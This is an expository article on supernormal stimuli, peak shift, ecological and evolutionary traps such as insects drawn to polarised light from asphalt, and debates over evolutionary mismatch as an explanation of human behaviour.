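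On this account, peak shift and supernormal stimulation are the same phenomenon, and Ghirlanda and Enquist's review found no difference in principle between them. But the account can't yet explain why animals generalise between tilted lines much as they do between colours, even though lines at every tilt overlap in the same small region near the centre.

### Artificial networks and their critics

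If exaggerated preferences follow from the way any recognition system works, an artificial one should develop them too. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, tested this with a simple neural network, a program of connected units whose connection strengths change during training. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, the output represented the female's response, and the training procedure imitated natural selection. Enquist and Arak concluded that recognition mechanisms are inevitably biased, and that these biases may be enough to explain why elaborate male ornaments evolved.

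In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, Dawkins and Guilford (1995) objected that a network with very few units may not behave like an animal's visual system. In particular, its response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses, they argued.

Bullock and Cliff (1996) showed in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* how much a modelling choice can matter. They rebuilt a later network by Enquist and Arak, which had seemed to show that animals evolve symmetrical patterns because they are easy to recognise from different angles. In this model, coloured patterns evolved alongside networks that had to recognise them in nine positions and four orientations a quarter-turn apart. Over 20 runs, Bullock and Cliff also got patterns that were significantly more symmetrical than random ones.

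They then turned the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees instead of 90, which is closer to the way real objects rotate. The patterns now evolved towards a single bold colour. Even runs that began with perfectly symmetrical patterns lost their complex symmetry, which had depended on the 90-degree turns. Bullock and Cliff also suspected that the bright colours came partly from the program's mutation method, which favoured extreme values. They thought the evolving patterns had exploited quirks of the simulation.

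This criticism damages the explanation of symmetry more than the explanation of exaggeration, which researchers could check against animals whose training they knew. In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained networks on tasks that animals had performed in published experiments, and the networks reproduced the animals' generalisation, peak shift and responses to intensity. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* reports a harder test, in which a simple network designed to explain other findings also reproduced how peak shift changes with certain training and testing procedures.

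Results still depend on how a model represents stimuli. Ghirlanda (2002) found that models can't reproduce the effects of intensity if that representation is too remote from the sense organs. However, biologists can measure how a receptor responds.

### Ornaments that exploit a preference

A male that exaggerates a feature females already respond to may win more matings. Biologists call this explanation of ornaments sensory bias. It requires the preference to be older than the ornament. A well-known test involves the swordtail, a small freshwater fish whose males have a long extension of the tail fin, called a sword. Females of the closely related platyfish prefer males with a sword, although male platyfish have none.

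Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, argues that females prefer apparent size rather than the sword itself. Experiments from 1998 indicate that females favour larger mates and that the sword makes a male look larger. A male can therefore look larger without the physiological demands of growing a bigger body. Male sailfin mollies get a similar effect from an enlarged dorsal fin. In videos, female mollies preferred males of their own species with a digitally added sword, so mollies might have evolved swords instead.

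The sword resembles the giant wooden egg because a female responds to apparent size, which normally correlates with real size. Unlike the egg, a successful sword spreads, because males that have one father more males with swords. Sensory bias thus creates feedback that pushes the signal further from what it once indicated.

Peak shift may also contribute to the evolution of signals. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe it as a directional but limited preference. Receivers that have learned to tell two kinds of signal apart would favour slightly more extreme versions. If signallers evolved to match, the next generation of receivers could learn from these more extreme signals, and small shifts could add up to a large exaggeration.

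### Images made for single neurons

Experiments on living brains avoid Dawkins and Guilford's complaint about oversimplified networks. In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. An image-generating network produced pictures, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined those that made a neuron fire most. After many rounds, the synthetic pictures made neurons fire more than the natural images used for comparison. Some of the synthetic pictures looked a little like animals or familiar people, and others were unrecognisable.

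In the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network that predicts activity in V4, an earlier stage of the visual system, to design images for particular recording sites. Many of the images raised activity above the levels natural images had produced.

Both experiments suggest that the image that makes a neuron fire most may be one that doesn't occur in the animal's natural surroundings. But a neuron's firing rate doesn't measure the animal's preference, because a monkey acts on the combined activity of a great many neurons. Neither experiment shows that a monkey would choose the synthetic picture over a real object, let alone give something up to see it.

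### What keeps preferences within bounds

Some limits on exaggeration are physical. A receptor has a maximum level of activity, and once a stimulus produces it, exaggerating the stimulus further has no added effect. Animals can also prefer a value well below the largest one offered, as Ross-Smith's chicks did with rods of different thicknesses.

An animal that has eaten enough responds less to food of every kind, so satiation limits how much it eats but does little to change which food it prefers. Satiation also depends on the object having its usual effects on the body. Similarly, incubation normally ends when the egg hatches, which a wooden egg never does.

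Learning from consequences can correct the preference. In the peak-shift example, if the animal repeatedly meets a stimulus at +1 and gets no reward, it may build up a second inhibitory curve. If that curve has the same height and width as the one at −1, their effects on the peak's position cancel and the peak returns to 0. But the animal has to notice the disappointing outcome and connect it with the stimulus, which is hard for a gull when the outcome comes weeks later. If the exaggerated object is itself rewarding, learning strengthens the preference for it.

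Endler and Basolo stress that sensory systems keep evolving and that populations differ in their biases, so a preference that reduces reproduction may not last. But selection won't remove a preference just because it sometimes leads to a bad choice. Suppose a female gains two extra offspring by choosing a truly large male and loses one by choosing a deceptive one. The preference increases her expected number of offspring as long as deceptive males make up less than two thirds of those she chooses. Above that share, females without the preference leave more descendants, if the population contains any such females.

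## Ecological and evolutionary traps in wild animals

A preference can survive natural selection if it misleads an animal only occasionally. But people who pave roads or put up lamps can make such mistakes common within a few years, much faster than most species can evolve.

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how sudden human changes to an environment can make a cue that used to go with good outcomes unreliable. In an evolutionary trap, rapid environmental change leads an organism to prefer an option that lowers its fitness although better ones are available. Biologists call it an ecological trap when the choice concerns habitat, including where to nest or lay eggs.

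### The evidence a trap requires

To show that a habitat is a trap, researchers have to measure which habitat the animals prefer and show that they survive or reproduce less well there. Robertson and Hutto set out these criteria in 2006, and Krams, Krama and colleagues restate them in *Ecological traps* (2021). Dead insects on a road aren't enough evidence, because they may have landed there by accident or had nowhere else to go. A trap is "severe" if animals prefer the worse habitat, and "equal-preference" if they use a good and a bad habitat equally readily. The second category stretches the definition, since the animals have no preference, but those that settle in the worse habitat still have fewer offspring than they could have had elsewhere.

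A trap also differs from a sink, a habitat where a local population can't sustain itself without newcomers. Animals may live in a sink only because stronger rivals have taken the better habitats.

Unlike a supernormal stimulus, a trap must carry a cost but need not involve exaggeration. A famous case that seems to involve both cost and exaggeration is the Australian giant jewel beetle, whose males judge potential mates by size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) summarises a 1983 report by Gwynne and Rentz on males that mobbed discarded beer bottles, which were short and brown with small bumps around the base. The males ignored fertile females nearby. They returned to females after the manufacturer redesigned the bottle without the bumps, which suggests that its size and colour were not enough without the texture. Males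 on bottles presumably lost matings, but Robertson and Blumstein give no figure for the loss.

### How traps form

Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* that a change can create a trap by making a bad option more attractive, making an attractive option worse, or both. The beer bottle was a new bad option that was attractive. Poachers make an attractive option worse when they hunt Andean bears in the best habitat. Both changes can happen below dams. Restoration has made some riverbeds there more suitable for salmon to lay eggs, but the dams restrict the flow late in the season, and more of the young die.

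An ecological trap can form without any exaggerated cue when an option that animals already find attractive gets worse. Krams and colleagues studied great tits in Latvian pine forest where sawflies had stripped the needles from some areas. The birds occupied 34 of 72 nest boxes in damaged forest (47 per cent) and 31 of 60 in healthy forest (52 per cent), and clutch size did not depend on the damage.

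The damaged trees held fewer insect larvae, which great tits feed to their young. Where the damage was worse, a smaller share of the chicks survived to leave the nest, and the survivors weighed less. Seventeen pairs in the healthy forest produced a second clutch, while no pair in the damaged forest did.

The birds seem to have chosen places that had a suitable hole, with little regard for the state of the trees, which fits an equal-preference trap. The boxes were the same in both kinds of forest, so the birds were not responding to an exaggerated cue in the damaged areas. Almost half the boxes in the healthy forest stayed empty, which suggests that the birds had better options. However, the boxes were only about 50 metres apart, so resident pairs may have kept other birds away from some of the empty ones.

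### Polarised light

The best-understood trap affects insects that lay their eggs in water. Light is a wave that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Direct sunlight vibrates in every such orientation, but light reflected from a flat water surface vibrates mostly horizontally. If *H* is the intensity of the horizontal part and *V* that of the vertical part, the degree of horizontal polarisation is

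*d* = (*H* − *V*) / (*H* + *V*).

Some light enters the water, bounces off the bottom and comes back out, which dilutes the polarised reflection. At one particular angle, the light reflected by the surface is purely horizontally polarised. Suppose the surface reflects 10 units of this light and the bottom returns *U* units of unpolarised light, half horizontal and half vertical. The degree of polarisation is then *d* = 10 / (10 + *U*). A pale, shallow pool that returns 10 units from the bottom has a *d* of 50 per cent, and a dark lake that returns 2.5 units has a *d* of 80 per cent. A smooth black surface returns almost nothing from below, so its *d* is close to 100 per cent.

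Light reflected from natural water bodies usually has a degree of polarisation (*d*) between about 30 and 80 per cent. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018) report in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* that solar panels, glass buildings, cars and asphalt commonly reach 95 to 100 per cent. Water used to be the main source of strongly polarised light on land, so insects could find it by this cue alone. The same cue can now lead them to lay their eggs on a road, where the eggs dry out.

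Robertson and colleagues tested whether flies prefer polarisation above the natural range. Beside five tributaries of the Hudson River, they set out trays of oil, which trapped any fly that landed. The trays came in five shades from white to black, with degrees of polarisation (*d*) of 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99 per cent. Only the 28 and 51 per cent trays resembled natural water. At each tributary, the researchers placed three rows of five trays, at 5, 10 and 50 metres from the bank. They ran the experiment for two hours on three evenings at each site, and moved the trays every 20 minutes so that no shade always had the best position.

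They caught 6,720 flies from 12 families that breed in water, and seven of these families had enough individuals to analyse. All seven responded most strongly to polarisation above the natural range. But at 10 metres from the river, two families seemed to avoid the black tray, and fewer of them landed in it than in the dark grey one.

Like the hypothetical gull A's preference for giant eggs, this response is probably a by-product of selection, which here acted on how insects respond to natural water.

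The darker trays also reflected less light, so the flies might have been avoiding brightness. Robertson and colleagues think this unlikely because bright, unpolarised light attracts some aquatic insects. Robertson and Blumstein cite a more direct test, in which solar panels stopped attracting insects after researchers added a white, non-polarising grid. The oil killed the flies before they could lay eggs on a road or panel, so the evidence of a fitness loss also comes from other studies.

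### Lamps, bridges and competing cues

Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, observed mayflies laying eggs on the road of a bridge in northern Hungary. Females fly upstream along the Danube before laying, which compensates for the downstream drift of their eggs and larvae. The bridge's lamps drew them up from the river, and they laid their eggs on the asphalt, which reflected horizontally polarised light, as water does. Some females landed on the road immediately, laid their eggs and died within about 15 minutes. About 99 per cent of the dead mayflies on the bridge were female.

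When the researchers also put polarised and unpolarised lights of equal intensity above the river, the polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies on average. Males coming to the bridge to moult landed mainly on pale concrete that hardly polarised light, so the same species uses different surfaces for different purposes.

Polarisation can matter less when brightness varies too. In *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Horváth (2018) hung three kinds of lamp over black and white oil-filled trays beside rivers at night. The black trays had maximum degrees of polarisation of 53 to 88 per cent, compared with 15 to 21 per cent for the white ones. The trays caught 75,992 insects. Five of the seven aquatic families analysed preferred the white trays, although earlier studies had found that such insects prefer more strongly polarised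 reflections.

Robertson and Horváth conclude that ordinary lamplight matters more than polarised reflections in night-time traps. Insects may respond to lamps as they do to the moon, which they use to navigate. This seems to conflict with the results from the Danube, but the two lights there were equally intense, whereas a white tray reflects much more lamplight than a black one. Polarisation may determine which of two equally bright lights insects choose, but matter less than a large difference in brightness. Of the seven families, only non-biting midges showed signs of preferring polarised light of particular colours.

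### Infected mantids and dragonflies

Asphalt can act as a trap without polarising light more strongly than water. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, studied mantids infected with hairworms. The worms grow inside the mantid but reproduce in water, and they make their host move towards horizontally polarised light and jump into the water.

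At 30 water bodies in Japan, *d* averaged 38 per cent for permanent water and 13 per cent for water that dries up. Strong polarisation is therefore a useful cue for a worm whose young would die in a drying pool. When the researchers put infected mantids in a greenhouse with four pools, the mantids entered the weakly polarising pool least often. Asphalt roads near the worms' habitats averaged 30 per cent, lower than permanent water, but the two ranges overlapped.

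More than 80 per cent of the mantids found on asphalt were infected, compared with less than 20 per cent of those in trees. Infected mantids leave the trees to look for water and might turn up on any kind of ground, so this difference alone doesn't show that asphalt attracts them. But in a second greenhouse test, they walked on asphalt more often than on three kinds of cement that polarised light less. At one site in Osaka, the researchers found more than 100 dead worms along about 500 metres of road in each of two years.

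The mantid sees the light and chooses where to go, but the behaviour evolved because it benefited the parasitic worm, so the fitness at stake is the worm's. The greenhouse tests compared pools with other pools and roads with other roads, so they don't show whether infected mantids would choose asphalt over permanent water.

Other animals are harder to fool. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) put out green trays and steel-lined trays, one of each with water and one dry, at 20 sites in Jalisco, Mexico. The degree of polarisation (*d*) in visible light was around 80 per cent for the green trays and around 20 per cent for the steel-lined ones. They estimated exposure to artificial polarisation by counting cars on satellite images, from none in a nature reserve to 257 in the most exposed area.

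The researchers recorded 136 dragonflies and damselflies from 17 species, and 130 of these were males. Two of the four most common species showed no preference among the trays. In a third, activity varied more between areas than between trays. The fourth, a damselfly, tended to favour the green trays, but this could have been chance. The researchers also found little evidence that insects in areas with more cars had evolved to avoid polarising surfaces. With so few visits, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference, and the behaviour of males is weak evidence of where females would lay their eggs. Still, attraction to polarised light does not make every aquatic insect equally vulnerable.

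### Which animals make mistakes

Signal detection theory analyses decisions based on uncertain evidence. In the earlier example, a bird had two options: accepting an egg or rejecting it. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022) consider three responses to something unfamiliar in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*: approaching, avoiding or ignoring it. These invented payoffs, in units of fitness, show how the choice works.

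| Response | If the object is good | If the object is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 4 | −10 |
| Ignore | 0 | −2 |
| Avoid | −1 | −1 |

If *p* is the probability that the object is good, approaching gives an average of 14*p* − 10, ignoring gives 2*p* − 2, and avoiding always gives −1. The best response is to avoid the object when *p* is below one half, ignore it between one half and two thirds, and approach it above two thirds.

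Selection can produce a response that suits how often a cue accompanied something good in the past, without the animal having to calculate anything. If 90 per cent of objects with the cue used to be good, approaching them gained 2.6 on average. If dangerous lookalikes reduce that share to 40 per cent, approaching loses 4.4 on average, but an animal with the old response will still approach.

This leads to several predictions about which animals will err, and *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* presents them with some evidence. An animal is more likely to respond correctly to a new danger that resembles a familiar one. Australian bush rats, for instance, reacted more strongly to new predators closely related to ones they already knew. Species that evolved among many kinds of predator should also do better than those from islands without predators.

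The harm done by past mistakes matters too. In the example, if ignoring a danger did 5 units of harm instead of 2, the animal should avoid any object with a *p* below about 0.64, and ignoring would never be the best response. A species from such an environment would be safer around new predators, but it might also flee from harmless tourists or avoid good restored habitat.

To predict a particular mistake, researchers also need to know which cues the animal uses. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) write in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* that scientists have a poor understanding of the sensory and cognitive mechanisms involved.

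### How often the evidence is complete

Robertson and Blumstein found 594 papers in a literature search. Only 43 of them, about 7 per cent, clearly demonstrated a trap in a species whose conservation status the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. To count, a paper had to show that animals preferred the worse option at least as much as the better one, and it had to include a reasonable measure of survival or reproduction. The 43 papers covered 100 species.

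The search also picked up papers that cited, or were cited by, three general works on traps, and the count left out species without an assessment, so the result doesn't mean that 93 per cent of attempts to find a trap failed. About half of the trapped species were endangered, but Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that this may simply reflect scientists' interest in rare animals.

Many studies find only part of the evidence needed to show a trap. Courtois and colleagues followed tree swallows in 400 nest boxes on 40 farms in Québec for ten years. They could not run choice experiments on that scale, so they inferred preference from which boxes the birds used and how early they settled. The swallows preferred farms with more insects in spring, but spring insect numbers did not predict how well they bred. They also preferred farms with many house sparrows, their main competitors for nest sites,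 and in some circumstances breeding success fell as the number of sparrows rose. Courtois and colleagues conclude only that several mechanisms could produce a trap.

*Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they otherwise rarely choose, when adults of their species were present. The study presents this as a potential trap.

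### Escape by learning and evolution

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives the mistake and gets another chance to choose. A mayfly that dies minutes after laying its eggs on asphalt never gets that chance. Frogs may breed more than once, but they often leave after laying, so a female may never find out that the pond dried up and killed her tadpoles.

Learning can even create a trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes gannets that learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish. The discards are easy to get, so each visit rewards the bird, but they are poor food for chicks.

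Populations can also evolve in response to traps. Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, discuss both learning and evolution as ways for native species to cope with invaders. Altermatt and Ebert (2016), cited by Robertson and Horváth, found that moths from populations with long exposure to urban light flew to light less than others did. Selection against a harmful attraction should be strong, but it may have little variation to act on if every member of a species finds water only by polarised light.

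### Effects on populations

A trap can kill huge numbers of animals without reducing the population much, if the survivors produce enough young to replace them. Robertson and Horváth cite an estimate that street lamps in Germany could kill more than 60 billion insects in one summer, but that figure doesn't show how many insects there would be the following year.

In models, a trap can drive a small population to extinction even when good habitat is plentiful. Suppose a trap has room for 10 animals, which leave an average of 0.5 surviving offspring each, while animals in good habitat leave 2. The animals fill the trap first because they prefer it. In a population of 100, 10 use the trap and 90 use good habitat, so the average is 1.85 offspring per animal. In a population of 12, 10 still use the trap, and the average drops to 0.75. If each animal must leave one offspring on average to keep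 numbers steady, a population below 15 shrinks towards extinction, while a larger one grows. Schlaepfer and colleagues warned in 2002 of a similar danger, that a population might fall below a critical size before it could adapt.

Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, simulated groups of local populations linked by migration. They ran each simulation with and without traps, and analysed 2,688 pairs in which the population without traps was not declining. Traps almost always did harm, and the median reduction in growth rate was about 45 per cent, but they were beneficial in a few runs. They did the most damage when they were common, attractive and greatly reduced fitness.

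But the median depends on the ranges chosen for the simulation and is not an estimate for real populations. The simulated traps made up 10 to 100 per cent of the habitat patches and were up to ten times as attractive as they would otherwise have been. In another model, from *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012), extinction was more likely when existing habitat deteriorated than when people added new trap habitat, and rapid evolution could save many populations.

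Robertson and Blumstein say that the view of traps as a threat to populations rests "almost entirely" on simulations like these. They cite two field cases in which a trap wiped out a population, one of Edith's checkerspot butterfly and one of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard, which had only two populations left. Artificial polarised light is the best-studied trap, but Robertson and colleagues say it is unclear whether it has reduced any population of aquatic insects. Sawada and colleagues say it is also unclear whether deaths on asphalt have reduced any hairworm population.

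## Evolutionary mismatch as an explanation of human behaviour

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that served fitness in an earlier environment does worse in the present one because the environment changed faster than the trait. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) treats traps, in which animals choose badly, as one kind of mismatch. Mismatch can also do harm when no choice is involved. For example, dark-skinned people who move to a country with little sun may make too little vitamin D.

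The idea of evolutionary mismatch is older than the term. In *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, Bourrat and Griffiths date this use of the word "mismatch" to 1988, but they mention a writer who in 1922 explained poor mental health as the result of cave men living in modern cities.

### Comparing environments and comparing traits

Every claim of mismatch involves a trait, an earlier environment, a present environment and a measure of success. If *W*(*T*, *E*) is the success of trait *T* in environment *E*, then on Bourrat and Griffiths' general scheme the trait is mismatched when

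*W*(*T*, *E*₂) < *W*(*T*, *E*₁),

where *E*₁ is normally the environment in which the trait evolved and *E*₂ is the present one. For evolutionary mismatch, success means the average result over the conditions a population meets. If a falling tree kills one of two identical animals, the dead one was unlucky, not mismatched.

In *Evolutionary mismatch*, Manus (2018) instead defines a mismatch as occurring when gene variants that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment. This definition compares rival variants in the new environment rather than one trait across two environments, and the two comparisons can give different results. The table gives invented numbers of surviving offspring.

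| New environment | Trait, before | Trait, now | Rival, before | Rival, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Richer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Selection still favours the trait in the harsher environment, even though its fitness is lower than it used to be. In the richer environment its fitness has risen, but selection now favours the alternative. Many human traits may fit the richer case, since technology has allowed the human population to grow enormously. People with such a trait can leave more descendants today than they would have in the Stone Age, even while selection is eliminating the trait.

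The earlier environment is also harder to identify than the usual picture of small bands on the African savannah suggests. Bourrat and Griffiths describe it as a weighted sum of the conditions a population met while the trait was evolving, so each trait has its own earlier environment. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms have them too, whereas the ability of some adults to digest milk is only a few thousand years old.

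Sometimes the environment changes within one lifetime. Lloyd and colleagues discuss Dutch people whose mothers were pregnant during a seven-month famine in the Second World War. Decades later, these people had more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. One explanation, which researchers call developmental mismatch, is that their metabolism adjusted before birth to suit a life of scarcity, but they grew up with plenty. Another is that hunger disrupted their normal development.

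### Whether a mismatch has to do harm

Lloyd and colleagues define mismatch as requiring harm to fitness or welfare, but the trait need not have been useful in the past. For example, birds on remote islands often lose their fear of predatory mammals. Losing it may have benefited them by reducing the time they spent on caution, or mutations may have eroded a fear that no longer affected their fitness. In either case, the birds are mismatched once predators arrive.

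Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, objects that this rules out beneficial mismatches by definition. On his account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection retained it, and a mismatch is any change in the environment that makes the trait less able, or unable, to produce that effect. For example, mice that live where there are no cats are better off, even though their mechanisms for escaping from cats no longer do what they evolved to do.

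Cofnas distinguishes four ways for a trait to fail. It may not develop properly, as when thalidomide in the womb stunts a child's arms. It may develop normally but have no effect, like the pale colouring of peppered moths after pollution had killed the pale lichens on English trees. The organism may misread its surroundings. Cofnas puts supernormal stimuli in this third category. Finally, the organism may read its surroundings correctly but respond in a way that no longer works.

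Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, also accept that mismatches can be beneficial, but only for adaptations that have lagged behind an environmental change. They call a mismatch "forced" when a new environment is imposed on the organism, and "hijacked" when a mechanism favours a new stimulus over the kind it evolved to process. The change may affect the cues a mechanism receives or the consequences of its response. For instance, people who prefer tall, masculine leaders may be responding to an old cue in organisations where physical strength no longer matters.

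The three definitions give different verdicts on the same cases.

| Case | Lloyd and colleagues | Cofnas | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice keep their defences where there are no cats | no | yes | yes |
| Neutral mutations remove a bird's fear, then predators arrive | yes | no | no |
| Contraception separates sex from reproduction | yes by fitness, often no by welfare | yes | yes |

This is largely a dispute about words, but it affects what a reader may infer. Under either Cofnas's or Li's definition, showing that modern life is mismatched doesn't show that it is harmful.

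### Exaggeration and mismatch are separate

Li and colleagues list the cuckoo chick as a hijacked mismatch with a natural cause. Its loud begging calls, they say, lure a mother bird into feeding it instead of her own young, though a common cuckoo chick has usually got rid of her young already. This classification is doubtful even by their own definition, which requires the environment to change faster than the mechanism can adapt. Where cuckoos have used reed warblers as hosts for many generations, cuckoos are part of the environment in which the warblers evolved, and the warblers are losing to a parasite that also evolves.

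If hosts counted as mismatched because they always lag slightly behind the parasite's latest adaptation, nearly every host and prey animal would be mismatched, and the term would no longer refer specifically to recent change. A better candidate would be a species that cuckoos have only just begun to parasitise, which may be true of barn swallows in north-eastern China.

Short sight is the reverse case, a possible mismatch without exaggeration. Print isn't an exaggerated version of a distant view, and children don't take up reading out of a visual preference for near objects. Li and colleagues class short sight as a forced mismatch. Sweets involve both exaggeration and mismatch, since they are recent and much sweeter than most foods our ancestors ate.

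### Adaptation executors

Any mismatch explanation assumes that a mechanism keeps working the same way after its original benefit has gone. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, expressed this by describing organisms as adaptation executors, not fitness maximisers. An adaptation executor responds to present cues through inherited mechanisms that exist because they raised fitness in the past. It does not work out which action would leave the most descendants now, as a fitness maximiser would.

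Cofnas takes an example from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, in which a cat is shut in a room with a steady supply of mice. At first the cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats. After several mice it kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks. Each step has its own appetite. The appetite for stalking lasts longest because most prey in the wild escapes, so a cat has to stalk far more often than it eats. If the cat were simply trying to get food, it would stop hunting when it was full.

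In Li and colleagues' dietary example, people still follow the rule "eat the sweetest-tasting things", and only the foods available have changed.

*Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* points out, however, that evolved mechanisms can produce different behaviour in different cultures while working as they should, so a habit isn't a mismatch merely because it is modern.

### Five premises, tested on short sight

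To explain a present behaviour or condition by mismatch, someone has to defend five premises:

1. The trait is an evolved adaptation.
2. It tracked a given cue.
3. The environment has changed in the relevant respect.
4. That change produces the present behaviour or condition.
5. The outcome is worse by a stated measure.

Short sight is a good case to test them on. *Stranger in a strange land* (2020) lists it with depression, obesity and insomnia among the conditions that researchers have attributed to mismatch. In a short-sighted eye, light from distant objects focuses in front of the retina, usually because the eyeball has grown too long.

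Evidence for an adaptation includes reliable development in all normal members of the species and a design that solves a problem of survival or reproduction. Heritability is a poor guide because, as Lloyd and colleagues explain, strong selection can use up the heritable variation in a trait. A trait that selection has shaped thoroughly may therefore show no heritability. The eye is a clear example of an adaptation. In the case of short sight, the adaptation is the process by which a child's eye takes shape in response to what the child sees, not the short sight itself.

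Researchers need to vary one feature at a time to identify the cue, as they did with polarised light and aquatic insects. Writers on short sight disagree about the cue. Lloyd and colleagues name the wide range of focal distances outdoors. Li and colleagues, following the biologist Daniel Lieberman, name the variety of moving things that people see while they are moving. A child playing outside gets both, along with much brighter light.

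Evidence of a relevant environmental change can come from history, archaeology and comparisons with people who live by foraging or small-scale farming. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, report that these people get 5 to 10 times as much daily physical activity as adults in postindustrial societies. They warn that these groups are not ancestral populations, because every human way of life keeps changing. For short sight, it is easy to accept that the environment has changed, because mass schooling and long days indoors became common long after the human eye evolved.

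Comparing two societies is not enough to establish the causal premise, because they also differ in sanitation, medical care and age. Lea and colleagues therefore require a link to a particular environmental variable and a mechanism that connects it to the condition. They find only a handful of clear genetic cases. In one, variants of the *APOL1* gene protect people in Africa against a parasite but raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans. Removing the suspected cause tests the premise more directly, as when a white grid stopped solar panels attracting aquatic insects.

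Li and colleagues report that people who are active outdoors are less often short-sighted, as the hypothesis predicts. But a child who can't see a ball clearly may prefer books, and parents may pass on both a susceptibility to short sight and a house full of books. Assigning children at random to extra time outdoors can rule out both explanations. Such a trial can't by itself show whether distance, movement or brightness makes the difference, so it could confirm the fourth premise without settling the second.

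Whether the outcome is worse depends on the measure. Short-sighted people see distant things less well, which is a loss of function. Bourrat and Griffiths note that explicit definitions in evolutionary medicine use fitness, and where glasses are cheap, the loss of fitness may be close to zero. Welfare is harder to judge because the reading that may harm a child's eyes also brings large benefits.

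The first two premises are usually harder to establish for behaviour than for eyesight. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. About half of people cooperate even when they play anonymously and only once. According to Cofnas, the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa explains this by an evolved mechanism for social exchange that takes no account of anonymity, because our ancestors never dealt with anyone anonymously. The change in the environment is plausible, but the mechanism is inferred from the same cooperation it is supposed to explain, and people who had merely learned to be fair would behave the same way.

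### Barrett's extension to human life

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) is the best-known attempt to apply Tinbergen's idea to people. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory developed for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, and that evolution hasn't kept up with technology. Other animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly in experiments, but people make their own, such as sugary drinks, huge-eyed soft toys, pornography and speeches about menacing enemies. She considers these stimuli a major cause of obesity, addiction to television and video games, and the wars of the last century.

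In presenting this thesis, Barrett describes other researchers' experiments on animals. Besides the familiar giant eggs, these include female chickadees that courted undersized males that researchers had fitted with small pointed caps, and passed over bigger males without caps. Both examples show a preference for an exaggerated cue, but some of her others don't. A fighting fish that attacks its reflection is responding to a rival of ordinary size and colour, and a hen that keeps laying after the farmer has taken her eggs isn't responding to anything exaggerated.

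Extending these findings from animals to people is an argument by analogy, and its strength varies with the case. A sugary drink clearly exaggerates a natural cue, sweetness. It is much less clear which natural cue a war exaggerates, or how one would directly compare the exaggerated version with the natural one. Lloyd and colleagues would not treat this as a reason against proposing the idea, since they consider a "just-so story" only an untested hypothesis, but the experiments on birds don't test the idea in people.

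Barrett recommends self-control as the remedy, because humans, unlike birds, can notice a supernormal stimulus and resist it. Lloyd and colleagues are less hopeful about willpower, which many people have already tried without success. They expect better results from changing the available options, for example by keeping certain foods out of the house.

Cofnas, drawing partly on an earlier book by Barrett, discusses a human case with some experimental support. Children who had never been to a tropical savannah judged from photographs that it would be the best environment to live in or visit. He suggests that the suburban lawn, greener and more even than any natural grassland, is a supernormal version of the savannah, and that people expose themselves to weedkillers to maintain it, one of which is associated with poorer sperm quality and more miscarriages. The children's judgements support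 a preference for savannah over other landscapes, but researchers would have to offer people a choice between a lawn and a savannah to show that the lawn is supernormal.

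## Objections to mismatch explanations and adaptive alternatives

The idea that a suburban lawn satisfies a taste for savannah assumes that people inherited this taste from ancestors who lived there. But children who have never seen a savannah might have learned to like open grass and scattered trees in parks. Critics of evolutionary psychology, which explains the human mind by the problems our ancestors had to solve, say that much of the field similarly assumes traits are inherited without ruling out that they are learned.

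### Finding ancestral mechanisms in modern minds

Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, describes a "matching problem" for evolutionary explanations of present behaviour. Researchers have to show that a mechanism in living people has the same function as one that selection favoured in their ancestors, that it descends from the ancestral mechanism, and that this descent is why the two share a function. Smith, a philosopher, argues that evolutionary psychologists can't show any of this, and that their field as they now understand it is therefore impossible.

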